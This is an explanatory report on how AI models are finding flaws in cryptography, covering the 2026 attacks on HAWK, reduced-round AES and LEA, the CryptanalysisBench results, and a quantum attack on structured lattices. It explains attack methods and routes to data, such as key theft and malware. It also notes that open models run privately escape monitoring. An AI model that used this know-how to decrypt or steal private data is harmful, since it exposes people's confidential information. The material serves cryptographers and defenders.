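# AI and broken encryption: how private data could be read, how much of it, and what acting on it would do

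## What encryption protects and the ways it can fail

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which nobody can read without a secret value called the key. Banks, hospitals, governments, messaging apps, phones and laptops rely on it. Because ciphertext is useless to a stranger, people can leave it in places they do not control, such as rented servers, laptops that thieves may take and cables that intelligence agencies may tap.

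Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat a cryptographic algorithm faster than by trying every key. Until recently, it was the work of a small community of human experts. It draws on mathematical reasoning and computer security, the two areas in which large language models have advanced fastest, according to *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026). AI might therefore make large amounts of private data readable, and a government, a criminal, a trader or an AI system itself might then act on it. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that AI has broken a full-strength encryption standard in use. Claims on social media in November that someone had broken RSA, an algorithm that protects online banking and much else, were false (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

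### Keys and signatures

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. The main example is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. AES splits data into 16-byte blocks and scrambles each one by repeating a mixing step, called a "round", 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on the length of the key. It is fast enough to encrypt a whole disk while the computer reads and writes. But both parties must already have the key, so symmetric encryption alone doesn't work for a browser and a shop that have never been in contact.

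Public-key encryption lets strangers agree on a secret over an open channel. Each user has a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key. In RSA, the two keys are related through prime numbers. If the primes are 3 and 11, the public key consists of their product, 33, and an exponent, say 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4^3 = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The sender transmits the 31. The owner raises it to a private exponent, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out the private exponent, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. In practice the product commonly has 2,048 bits, about 617 decimal digits, and nobody has published a way to factor such a number in a feasible time on an ordinary computer.

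Elliptic curves offer another way to do this. Two parties each pick a secret number, s and r, and send each other g^s and g^r, using an arithmetic in which raising to a power is easy but recovering the exponent is very hard. Both can then compute g^(rs), but an eavesdropper cannot. ML-KEM, a newer standard, replaces these operations with matrix arithmetic, as Patton and Schwabe (2025) explain in *Prepping for post-quantum*. It is a form of post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves, but nobody has built one yet.

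A digital signature is a mathematical proof of who issued a message. The owner of a private key produces the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. An attacker who breaks a signature algorithm can forge messages, software updates or website certificates. This does not let the attacker read anything already encrypted, but they might use a forged certificate to trick people into sending them new secrets.

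Most systems combine these tools. When a laptop encrypts its disk, it generates a random AES key, encrypts the data with it, and then has to protect that key. Software can turn the user's password into a second key and use it to encrypt ("wrap") the AES key, so changing the password requires rewrapping one short key rather than re-encrypting the disk. A hardware chip can also hold the AES key and release it only after the user enters the correct PIN. In encrypted email, the sender encrypts the message with an AES key, encrypts that key with the recipient's public key, and attaches it to the message. In a web session, the browser checks the site's signature, the two sides agree on a shared key by public-key methods, and a symmetric cipher encrypts everything after that.

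### The security level

An algorithm's security level measures how much work the best known attack needs. A level of n bits means about 2^n operations. AES with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If an attacker could test 10^18 keys a second, trying them all would take about 11 trillion years, and on average the right key would turn up halfway through. That rate is generous to the attacker, because the fastest supercomputers perform on the order of 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and testing one key takes many operations. Each additional bit doubles the work. At the same rate, 2^80 operations would take two weeks and 2^112 would take about 165 million years.

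In the NIST draft *Recommendation for Key Management*, Barker and Barker (2025) rate AES-128 at 128 bits of security, RSA with a 2,048-bit key at 112, and RSA with a 3,072-bit key at 128. RSA needs much longer keys because factoring a number is far quicker than trying every possible private key. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key also gives 128 bits of security. These figures are estimates based on published attacks, and nobody has proved that no better attack exists.

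When a system uses several algorithms, the weakest one sets the strength of the whole. In an example from Barker and Barker, two parties use the smallest version of ML-KEM to establish a 256-bit AES key. Their data then has at most 128 bits of security, because an attacker would target the ML-KEM exchange instead of AES.

### Theoretical and practical attacks

Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when an attack on it needs less work than its designers claimed, even if nobody could carry the attack out. Fluri and colleagues give the example of an attack that takes 2^90 operations against a scheme with a claimed security level of 128 bits. Such an attack is theoretical, meaning that it improves on earlier attacks on paper but nobody could run it against keys of the size in use. A practical attack runs on existing machines against a system in use.

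No known attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 is useful in practice, so researchers attack versions with fewer rounds. The best attack on five rounds takes about 2^16 steps, which any computer can do instantly. Six rounds take about 2^40. Seven rounds, still three short of the full cipher, take 2^99 steps according to figures collected by Fluri and colleagues, or about 20,000 years at the rate above. The seven-round attack also needs 2^97 blocks of data encrypted under the same key, while a one-terabyte disk holds about 2^36. Attacks of this sort also usually assume that the attacker can choose what the victim encrypts, which a thief with a stolen disk cannot do.

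Outsiders can also check a practical attack more easily than one that exists only on paper. Anyone can run the code for a practical attack and see whether it recovers the key, but checking a paper attack takes experts who can follow the argument. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) warns in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that AI models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real.

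An encryption scheme can fail suddenly, with little warning. SIKE had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process for post-quantum encryption when researchers published an attack in 2022 that broke it in about an hour on an ordinary PC.

### Four ways protection fails

A flaw in the algorithm is the rarest failure and the widest. How likely it is depends on the type of algorithm. Designers of symmetric ciphers are free to make the scrambling as messy as they like, and can add rounds if they are worried; Green compares the result to a tractor that a farmer has driven into quicksand and buried under cement. Public-key encryption needs a mathematical problem with enough structure for the owner of the private key to undo what everyone else cannot, and people have found only a handful of those. A general method for one of them would bring down every scheme built on it. (The complexity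 theorist Russell Impagliazzo even described a possible world in which symmetric encryption works and public-key encryption cannot exist.)

AI could add far more labour to the search for flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) puts the number of active cryptography researchers at a few thousand, with perhaps a few hundred in any one post-quantum subfield. It also notes that a successful key recovery is easy to verify, which gives developers a clean signal for training models. Fluri and colleagues built a benchmark of 191 cryptographic schemes, mostly the losers of NIST competitions, and tested five models on it. Each model broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical breaks. Of the 142 with no known practical attack, each broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. Two models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of a cipher called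 SpoC, which is not a standard. Three of the benchmark's authors work at Anthropic, the AI company that makes three of the five models, but the attacks run and others can check them. The results are evidence that models can find new flaws in designs that experts have examined less closely, but we can infer rather little about AES from them.

An implementation flaw is an error in the software that applies an algorithm, not in the algorithm itself. If a program's random-number generator can produce only a million different keys, an attacker needs at most a million attempts, however long the keys are. Other errors leak parts of the key or skip a check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found implementation flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared collections of code that other programs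 use for encryption. Developers can usually repair such a flaw much faster than the world can replace an algorithm. But if the flaw produced weak keys, the repair doesn't protect ciphertext encrypted with them that an attacker has already copied.

Encryption can fail because an attacker guesses or steals the key, even if the algorithm and the software are both perfect. Barker and Barker compare a key to the combination of a safe, since even the strongest safe is no use once a burglar knows the combination. A password is often the easiest part to attack. Eight random lowercase letters allow about 2^38 possibilities, so a disk encrypted with 128-bit AES may in effect have only 38 bits of protection if such a password unlocks it, although good software deliberately slows each guess. AI could rank guesses using information about the owner, write a message that persuades someone to hand over a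 password, or break into the server where a company keeps its keys.

An attacker with access to an unlocked device doesn't need to break its encryption. People have to decrypt data to use it, and malicious software on the phone or laptop can then copy what the owner sees. AI can help attackers find the flaws that let such software in. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every program its researchers tried. An AI assistant that has the owner's permission to read files and mail already sees the data unencrypted.

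### Which failure exposes which data

The table is based on common designs. A password or a chip protects the disk's AES key, and the vault's key is derived from a master password. The web session uses a public-key exchange followed by AES, and each archived email has its own AES key, encrypted with the recipient's public key. Products differ. For example, a vault that lets users share entries may also use public keys.

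| Stored data | Practical break of the public-key algorithm | Practical break of AES | Implementation flaw | Guessed or stolen key | Unlocked device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted disk | Nothing | The whole disk | The disk, if the flaw weakens or leaks its key | The whole disk, if the attacker has it or a copy | Whatever the user can open |
| Cloud backup | Nothing, unless a public key protects the AES key | The whole backup | Backups that the faulty software made | One customer's backup, or many if the provider's master key leaks | Files the device can restore |
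| Password vault | Nothing | The whole vault | Vaults that the faulty software made | The whole vault, and the accounts it opens | Every entry, while the vault is open |
| Recorded web session | The session | The session | Sessions with predictable or leaked keys | One session, if the thief gets its key | Usually nothing from the recording, but perhaps the same account |
| Archived encrypted email | Every message locked to a key the attacker breaks | Every message | Messages that the faulty software encrypted | Every message locked to the stolen private key | The archive, if the mail program can open it |

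So breaking RSA would not open a disk locked only by AES and a password, because the disk's encryption doesn't use RSA. It would open old email whose AES keys RSA protects, and the recorded web session is exposed for the same reason. This exposure is why some adversaries store ciphertext today and expect to read it later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Martin reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, typically together with an older algorithm, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both. Many sessions also have forward secrecy (fresh keys for each session, which both sides then delete), so a thief who later steals the server's long-term key cannot use it to decrypt old recordings.

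A break of a signature algorithm alone would open none of the five. A practical break of AES could open all of them.

Whether anyone can read encrypted data depends on the particular file and the particular failure. A flaw in an algorithm affects every system that uses it, including ciphertext from years ago, but how much an attacker can read depends on how much ciphertext they have and how much computation it takes to decrypt. If breaking each RSA key took a month on a supercomputer, an intelligence agency could read data from a few chosen targets, whereas if it took a second on a laptop, anyone who had whole archives could read them.

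Mathematics does not settle the third question, which is what acting on the data would do. An agency that acts on encrypted data may reveal that it can read it, and according to AI Frontiers, agencies that discovered a break have tended to keep it secret. A criminal who wants a ransom has to tell the victim that the data has been read. People may also act because they mistakenly believe the encryption has been broken.

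## Claude's attacks on HAWK and reduced AES, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found two attacks on cryptographic algorithms themselves, rather than on the software that uses them. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a post-quantum standard. The other speeds up the best attack on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten.

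Neither attack lets anyone read private data. HAWK only makes signatures, so someone who recovers a key can forge messages but has nothing to decrypt. Nobody had deployed HAWK either. The AES attack works only on a reduced version of the cipher and needs far more data than exists in the world. But both attacks are unusually well documented, so they give some idea of what it costs to have an AI model search for flaws that experts have missed.

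### The problem behind HAWK

A lattice is a regular grid of points, such as the corners of the squares on graph paper. A basis is a set of arrows that reach every point of the grid when you add and subtract them. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are a basis for graph paper, and so are (2, 1) and (1, 1). A HAWK secret key is a basis with fairly short arrows. In the size called HAWK-512, the grid has 1,024 dimensions.

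The public key gives the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, but not their directions. For the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1), it would contain their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and the number 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which fixes the angle. Anyone can find two arrows that fit these numbers by trying a few points near the origin, but in 1,024 dimensions there are too many points to try. Finding arrows that fit is a form of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the rotation that carries one description of a lattice onto another. An attacker who finds any basis that fits the public key can sign messages in the owner's name.

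HAWK signs quickly, its signatures are only 555 bytes, and it needs only whole-number arithmetic. On 14 May, NIST (2026) announced nine candidates for the third round of its signature competition and expected the round to last about two years. HAWK was the only candidate that used lattices. Saarinen (2026) points out in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that NIST had also asked for more analysis of the particular lattice problem on which HAWK depends, which is the problem the attack targeted.

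### The hidden symmetry

An automorphism, or symmetry, of a lattice is a movement that puts it back onto itself without changing any distances, as a quarter turn does to graph paper. Some symmetries of a HAWK key are obvious from how the scheme works and don't help an attacker. In a 2025 paper titled *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles proved that anyone who knew another symmetry, a "nontrivial automorphism", could reduce the problem to a lattice of at most half the size. Pulles is one of HAWK's designers. Nobody knew how to find such a symmetry from a public key.

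Mythos found a way, which Straznickas and Weis (2026) describe in full in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The entries of a HAWK key are polynomials in a number ζ, one of whose powers equals 1. Replacing ζ with −ζ flips the sign of every odd power, so 3 + 2ζ becomes 3 − 2ζ, and equations involving sums and products still hold. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem used complex conjugation instead.

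The attack looks for the matrix V = B⁻¹B′, where B is the secret key and B′ is the key after the sign flip. V measures how far the flip changes the key. An attacker can't calculate V directly without B, but V satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients anyone can work out from the public key. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice. It has n dimensions, compared with 2n for the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors.

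The new lattice is also almost a square grid. After rescaling, n/2 + 1 of its perpendicular directions have a spacing of 1 and the other n/2 − 1 have a spacing of √2. A method by Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, can find the perpendicular directions of such a lattice by repeatedly finding shortest vectors in n/2 + 1 dimensions. Once the attacker has V, van Gent and Pulles' method turns it into a working key.

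The work of finding a shortest vector grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A common estimate is 2^(0.292d) operations for d dimensions, so halving d halves the exponent, which is the security level in bits. For HAWK-256, the designers expected an attacker to work in 211 dimensions, but the new attack needs only 129. By this estimate, the work falls from about 2^62 operations to about 2^38. Anthropic's announcement gives the drop as 2^64 to 2^38. Ivezic (2026) noticed this mismatch in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*. The search becomes about 17 million times easier by the paper's figures and about 67 million times easier by the announcement's.

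| Size | Dimensions searched | Operations for one search | Logic gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211, now 129 | 2^62, now 2^38 | No total given |
| HAWK-512 | 452, now 257 | 2^132, now 2^75 | 2^150, now 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, now 513 | 2^274, now 2^150 | 2^288, now 2^182 |

The last column uses a more detailed model that counts elementary logic operations, or gates. In that model, one search against HAWK-512 takes 2^86 gates, and the attack may need up to 2^22 searches, for a total of up to 2^108 gates. At 10^18 gates a second, 2^108 gates would take about 10 million years.

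Straznickas and Weis also give a less certain estimate of about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512, based on how such searches tend to behave in practice. That would take less than a month at the same rate, but the count leaves out memory access. They have not tried this attack, and Anthropic describes the larger sizes as still impractical to attack.

They did run the attack on HAWK-256, a practice size that the designers published for cryptanalysts to test and never proposed for real use. Their program recovered secret keys for two public keys, taking a few hours each on a single 96-core server, and signatures made with the recovered keys passed the official check. The attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising. According to Anthropic, it doesn't affect lattice-based cryptography in general either. (The theoretical attack on structured lattices that appeared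 in November is separate.)

### The withdrawal of HAWK

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page now records the withdrawal. It came about 17 hours after publication, according to a newsletter from the security vendor Qtonic Quantum (2026) that summarises the discussion on NIST's public mailing list.

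The designers could have restored HAWK's original security level by roughly doubling the key size, but they concluded that this, or a move to a more complicated lattice, would make HAWK uncompetitive. One participant in the discussion had already pointed out that a public key and signature at HAWK's largest size together took up about as much space as those of ML-DSA-44, which NIST has standardised. So the attack removed the reason for choosing HAWK, even though nobody could break a key of the size people would have used.

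A second AI-assisted attack on HAWK came to light in the same discussion. Hengyi Luo said he produced it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and minimal human guidance. His draft is dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. According to Ivezic, Luo's attack uses a different mathematical approach and needs short vectors in 3n/4 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-512 that is 385 dimensions instead of 257, though the vectors need only be approximately the shortest. The result is weaker than Anthropic's, but it is some evidence that the ability to find such attacks isn't limited to one company's unreleased model.

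### Seven rounds of AES

The AES result improves a meet-in-the-middle attack, which saves time by using memory. Suppose a cipher encrypts each block twice, using two separate 20-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^40 attempts. But an attacker who has one block before and after encryption can encrypt the original block under all 2^20 possible first keys and store the results in a table. They can then decrypt the encrypted block under all 2^20 possible second keys and look up each result in the table. A match reveals both keys, and the whole search takes about 2^21 operations.

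AES doesn't split in half so neatly. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Derbez, Fouque and Jean, 2013) describes an attack that uses a large table of the ways the middle rounds can behave on a set of related inputs. The attacker guesses nine bytes of key material from the outer rounds, uses the guess to strip those rounds away, and checks whether the result matches an entry in the table. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^9, or 2^72, possible guesses.

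Mythos found a way to avoid guessing one of the nine bytes. AES repeatedly replaces each byte with another according to a fixed table called the S-box. The S-box takes the inverse of the byte in a number system with 256 elements and then applies a simple linear formula. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini use that structure to build a fingerprint of the middle rounds, which they call a "Möbius bridge". The fingerprint is the same whatever the ninth byte is. Similarly, photographs of a triangle at different magnifications show different side lengths but the same ratios between them, so someone who compares the ratios doesn't have to try every magnification.

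One look-up therefore replaces 256. But the new fingerprint takes longer to calculate than the old one. Ivezic reports that the direct method needs about 2^19 look-ups, or half a million, for each entry, which would take more time than the attack saves. Mythos found shortcuts that reduce this to about 2^8.6, or 390. The estimated running time of the whole attack then falls from 2^99 to between 2^91.4 and 2^89.3, depending on the measure used, a reduction by a factor of about 200 to 800.

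The attack is far from practical because of the data it requires. The attacker must choose 2^105 blocks and have the victim encrypt all of them under the same key. At 16 bytes a block, that is 2^109 bytes, or about 6.5 × 10^32. Storing that much would take 650 billion billion one-terabyte disks. If a billion machines each encrypted 10 gigabytes a second, they would need about two million years to finish.

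Mythos's improvement does not reduce this amount of data. Cryptographers often rate an attack by its largest requirement, whether time, data or memory, so a faster calculation makes no difference to the rating when data is the largest. Nasr and Carlini therefore also give a version that trades some of the time saved for a smaller amount of data. Its largest requirement is 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the equivalent version of the 2013 attack, an improvement of about 6.5 times rather than hundreds of times. These attacks apply only to seven rounds of AES, and the best known attack on all ten is only about four times faster than trying every key.

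### How the model found them

The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on things like keeping track of ideas and choosing software libraries. Several copies of Mythos worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

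For AES, a researcher built a system that let the model propose ideas and test them with experiments. At first the model wouldn't seriously attempt the problem. One early run ended with the model saying there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher, which Ivezic remarks was the correct answer. The researcher told the model that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own setup to search for new ideas, which led to some progress on six-round AES.

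The researcher then asked for an attack on seven rounds. Over the next three days the model received only three substantive prompts, none of which contained any cryptography. They told it to look for new attacks, not simple ones, turned down its proposal to switch to another cipher, and encouraged it to keep going. The idea for the fingerprint came at the end of those three days, and turning it into the full attack took a few more days. By then the model had written about a billion tokens (the word fragments that make up a language model's text). *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a technical commentary, adds that the model didn't choose to study AES or decide to publish the result.

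Each attack cost roughly $100,000 in computing, not counting the researchers' time. That is a small sum for a government or a large criminal group, though we can't tell from two successes how many searches fail. Judging by the prompts, the people running such a search may not need to know much cryptography, but they do need a model as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

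### Checking the results

The model took about a week to produce the AES attack. Two researchers needed nearly a month and several hundred hours to convince themselves that it was correct, partly because they had to learn the cryptography as they went. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they released code for each experiment in the paper, but nobody can run the whole attack.

The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it runs from start to finish. HAWK's designers reviewed it before publication. Cryptographer Daniel Apon told the mailing list that the result had checked out independently, within about five hours of the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum.

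On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green calls the HAWK result "very meaningful" because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. He considers the AES result a small advance, interesting mainly for its technique, and isn't sure how much of the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail.

Green also points out that the HAWK attack combines existing tools and invents no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks AI is especially good at searching thoroughly for such combinations. Saarinen likewise says that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients. They had even written some of the tools themselves and still hadn't put them together. This is worrying because the designers of other schemes may well have missed similar attacks.

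AI can also make it easier to check a claimed attack. In June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) proposed a much stronger attack, which would need only moderately more computation as the keys got longer. It relied on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. The attack makes random guesses until one succeeds, so the computation it needs depends on how quickly the number of guesses grows. In a toy version with n = 8, 17 of 2,467 guesses succeeded. With n = 16, none of 51 did. When n doubled, a quantity tied to the number of guesses rose about 360-fold, compared with about eightfold under the growth the paper claimed. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions and published his analysis ten days after the paper appeared.

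Cong Ling, one of the paper's authors, later wrote to the mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". He said his group had also published another method for reducing the dimensions of a related problem, which might have led to an attack on HAWK, and that AI had outpaced them in both cases. He could imagine a worst case in which AI breaks every human-designed cryptosystem. That scenario goes well beyond the evidence from HAWK, which was four years old and used a lattice problem that cryptographers had studied much less than AES.

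Cryptographers on the list soon worried about how many claims they would have to check. Ivezic recounts that Saarinen argued AI-assisted attacks should always come with proofs that a computer can check or with working demonstrations on smaller versions, and that Apon called for agreed rules for judging them. This would help standards bodies, which need to know whether a theoretical attack is correct. It matters less to someone who wants to read stolen files, because they need an attack that runs and can tell that it works when the files open.

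### Less-studied ciphers

Anthropic also described preliminary results on other ciphers. The most striking is an attack by Mythos on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, an international standard for small devices with little computing power. The best previously published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations, so nobody could run it. Mythos's attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted plaintexts, about 17 gigabytes if each is a 16-byte block, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers can choose a random key and check that the attack recovers it, so they are more confident in this result than in the one on AES. But they were still working out exactly how much data the attack needs and why some keys are harder to recover than others.

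Mythos also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher. The published attack on those rounds needed more than 2^70 plaintext pairs and 2^90 decryptions. Mythos improved existing attacks on three other algorithms (Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1) by less than a factor of ten.

None of these attacks threatens data protected by the full ciphers, because LEA has 11 more rounds than the attack can break and Serpent has 26 more. But the LEA attack went from impossible to taking under an hour, which suggests that published attacks on less popular ciphers may be a poor guide to their strength. Ivezic thinks the most exposed designs are those that hardly anyone has examined, such as proprietary ciphers in industrial equipment and national algorithms outside the main standards. If AI makes private data readable through a flaw in an algorithm, it seems more likely to start with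 data protected by one of those designs than with data protected by AES.

### CryptanalysisBench

CryptanalysisBench, published at the same time, tests this ability more systematically. Fluri and colleagues' collection includes 50 hash functions (which condense data into a short fingerprint) and 63 post-quantum schemes. The designers of these schemes left the weaknesses by accident, whereas many earlier tests of AI used toy ciphers or puzzles with deliberate flaws.

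For each scheme, the model receives the source code and has to write a program that wins a precisely defined game, such as recovering the key or forging a message. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the queries the rules allow. The benchmark reruns each submitted attack with fresh random values, so an attack that worked once by luck doesn't count.

Many of the schemes with known breaks appear in published papers, so a model might simply remember the answer. Fluri and colleagues read the records of the successful attempts to see how the models had found their attacks. Some models recalled a known attack, but in many cases they found a different weakness or a variant of the published attack. When models failed on these schemes, they had usually identified the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before they could turn it into working code. That kind of failure should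 become rarer as computing gets cheaper. Mythos 5, the strongest of the five models, clearly outperformed the others when it had more computing power.

The 142 schemes with no known practical attack are the harder test. The successes there include an attack on SpoC that needs only two queries. Mythos 5 also found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a post-quantum encryption scheme, and an attack that exploits it. Some other successes, such as those against LIMA and DAGS, are less impressive because the models exploited details that the specifications had left open, which is more like finding a flaw in the software.

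Fluri and colleagues also made weaker versions of these 142 schemes by shortening keys or removing rounds, and the models broke between 24 and 61 across these versions. Claude Opus 4.8 helped choose how to weaken most of the schemes. The changes sometimes introduced accidental bugs that the models exploited, so a high score may partly reflect mistakes in building the test.

The benchmark also includes a set of much harder targets, such as seven-round AES, and Fluri and colleagues say models are still far from exhausting it. But even the weakest of the five models on the schemes with known breaks, GLM-5.2, solved about two-thirds of them. GLM-5.2 is free to download, and anyone with enough hardware can run it privately, so no company could notice what they were trying to break.

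## The theoretical attack on structured lattices, November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on the mathematics behind two standardized algorithms, ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA. Four months earlier, it had attacked HAWK, which never became a standard. According to A News, the company credited the new results to unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind both standards faster than any earlier method, but only when those problems are far larger than the ones in use.

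The algorithm doesn't let anyone read encrypted data. It needs a large quantum computer, and at the sizes used in practice it is much slower than known attacks. But a practical attack on ML-KEM would be more serious than the one on HAWK, because it could expose recorded web sessions.

### Equations with small errors

Both standards depend on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Suppose Alice picks two secret numbers, x = 4 and y = 7. She works with remainders after division by 23, so that 34 becomes 11, and publishes three equations:

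- 5x + 2y = 12
- 3x + 9y = 5
- 8x + y = 16

The true right-hand sides are 11, 6 and 16. Alice has added 1 to the first, subtracted 1 from the second and left the third unchanged. Anyone could find x and y by school algebra without those errors, but solving the first two equations as given produces x = 9 and y = 18, which is far from the secret. The errors grow because the algebra multiplies and combines the equations.

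Anyone could still crack this example by trying all 529 pairs and keeping those that nearly fit. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has 512 unknowns and uses remainders after division by 3,329. Its public key consists of such equations and its private key is the solution, so anyone who could solve them could recover every secret sent using that public key.

LWE is a lattice problem because the error-free right-hand sides for all possible secrets form a lattice. The published numbers are a point slightly off that lattice, and an attacker who finds the nearest lattice point removes the errors.

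### Rings and modules

With 512 unknowns and 512 equations, plain LWE has 262,144 random coefficients. Ring-LWE produces most of them by a rule. Each new row is the previous one shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. For example, the row (5, −2) is followed by (2, 5). The length of the row is called the ring degree, n. With n = 256, a single row determines a block of 256 equations, and computers can multiply by such a block very quickly.

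Module-LWE arranges several of these blocks in a larger grid. The number of blocks along each side is the rank, k. ML-KEM-512 has n = 256 and k = 2, so 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 coefficients. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that Module-LWE covers the range between the other two problems, becoming Ring-LWE when k = 1 and plain LWE when each block shrinks to a single number. Cryptographers call the versions with blocks "structured" and plain LWE "unstructured".

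The designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA chose structured lattices for efficiency. Lattice schemes are bulky even with the structure. According to Patton and Schwabe, a key exchange takes 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM-768, the middle version, and 64 bytes with a modern elliptic curve.

A pattern in the equations might help an attacker. Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev had given some theoretical reassurance by proving that anyone who can solve Ring-LWE can also find fairly short vectors in every "ideal lattice", a lattice with the same kind of regularity. Ring-LWE is therefore hard if finding such vectors is hard in even one ideal lattice. But the proof doesn't show whether the task is easier in ideal lattices than in ordinary ones.

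The other reassurance came from experience. According to the official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, the best known attacks made no use of the lattice's structure. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein quoted this statement on his cr.yp.to blog (2026). He was already arguing in June that this structure was only one part of what an attacker could target.

### How the cost grows

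Anthropic's algorithm does use the structure. It applies to certain problems on module lattices, including some variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, and runs in quasi-polynomial time as n grows. These details come from an assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, several of whom had received the results on 16 November. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) summarizes the assessment in full.

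An attack takes exponential time if the number of steps has n itself in the exponent, as in 2^(n/2). Doubling n squares that number. An attack takes polynomial time if the number of steps is a fixed power of n, such as n³, and doubling n only multiplies it by eight. Quasi-polynomial time lies in between, because the exponent is a power of the logarithm of n, and logarithms grow very slowly. For example, log₂ 256 is 8 and log₂ 1,048,576 is only 20.

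Such an attack can need fewer operations than older attacks at enormous sizes but more at the sizes used in practice. As an invented example, suppose the best older attack needs 2^(n/2) operations and the new one needs 2^(2 × (log₂ n)³).

| Ring degree n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^4,394 |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 | 2^5,488 |
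| 1,048,576 | 2^524,288 | 2^16,000 |

The new attack becomes faster than the older one at about n = 9,100, where both need around 2^4,550 operations. A theorist would call the new attack a huge improvement because its advantage keeps growing as n increases, but nobody could run either attack at any size in the table.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both stay in the top row. Their designers made the stronger versions by adding blocks rather than lengthening them, so ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 have ranks of 3 and 4 but the same ring degree, n = 256. CIRG's warning about slower growth applies to scaling the schemes up by raising n, which would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

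A higher rank doesn't rule out an attack through Ring-LWE, though. *Beyond LWE* cites a proof by Albrecht and Deo that Module-LWE reduces to Ring-LWE with a larger modulus (the number one divides by to get the remainders). For ML-KEM-512, the modulus would rise from 3,329 to its square, about 11 million. A good enough algorithm for Ring-LWE at n = 256 could therefore threaten the standards too.

### The cost at real sizes

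According to CIRG, Anthropic's algorithm would not come close to breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards, even with 2^1000 quantum operations. At 10^18 operations a second, that many would take more than 10^275 years. The attack is vastly slower than guessing the 256-bit shared key that ML-KEM-512 produces, which would take at most 2^256 attempts.

CIRG's figure counts steps, while NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the size of the machine as at least 2^1000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. A machine with that many qubits would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

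CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon and says the important question is whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. In the invented example, changing the cube of the logarithm to a square would reduce the computation at n = 256 from 2^1,024 to 2^128, the same as for the older attack. The real algorithm may not allow so large a reduction, but theorists often find refinements of this sort after a result first appears.

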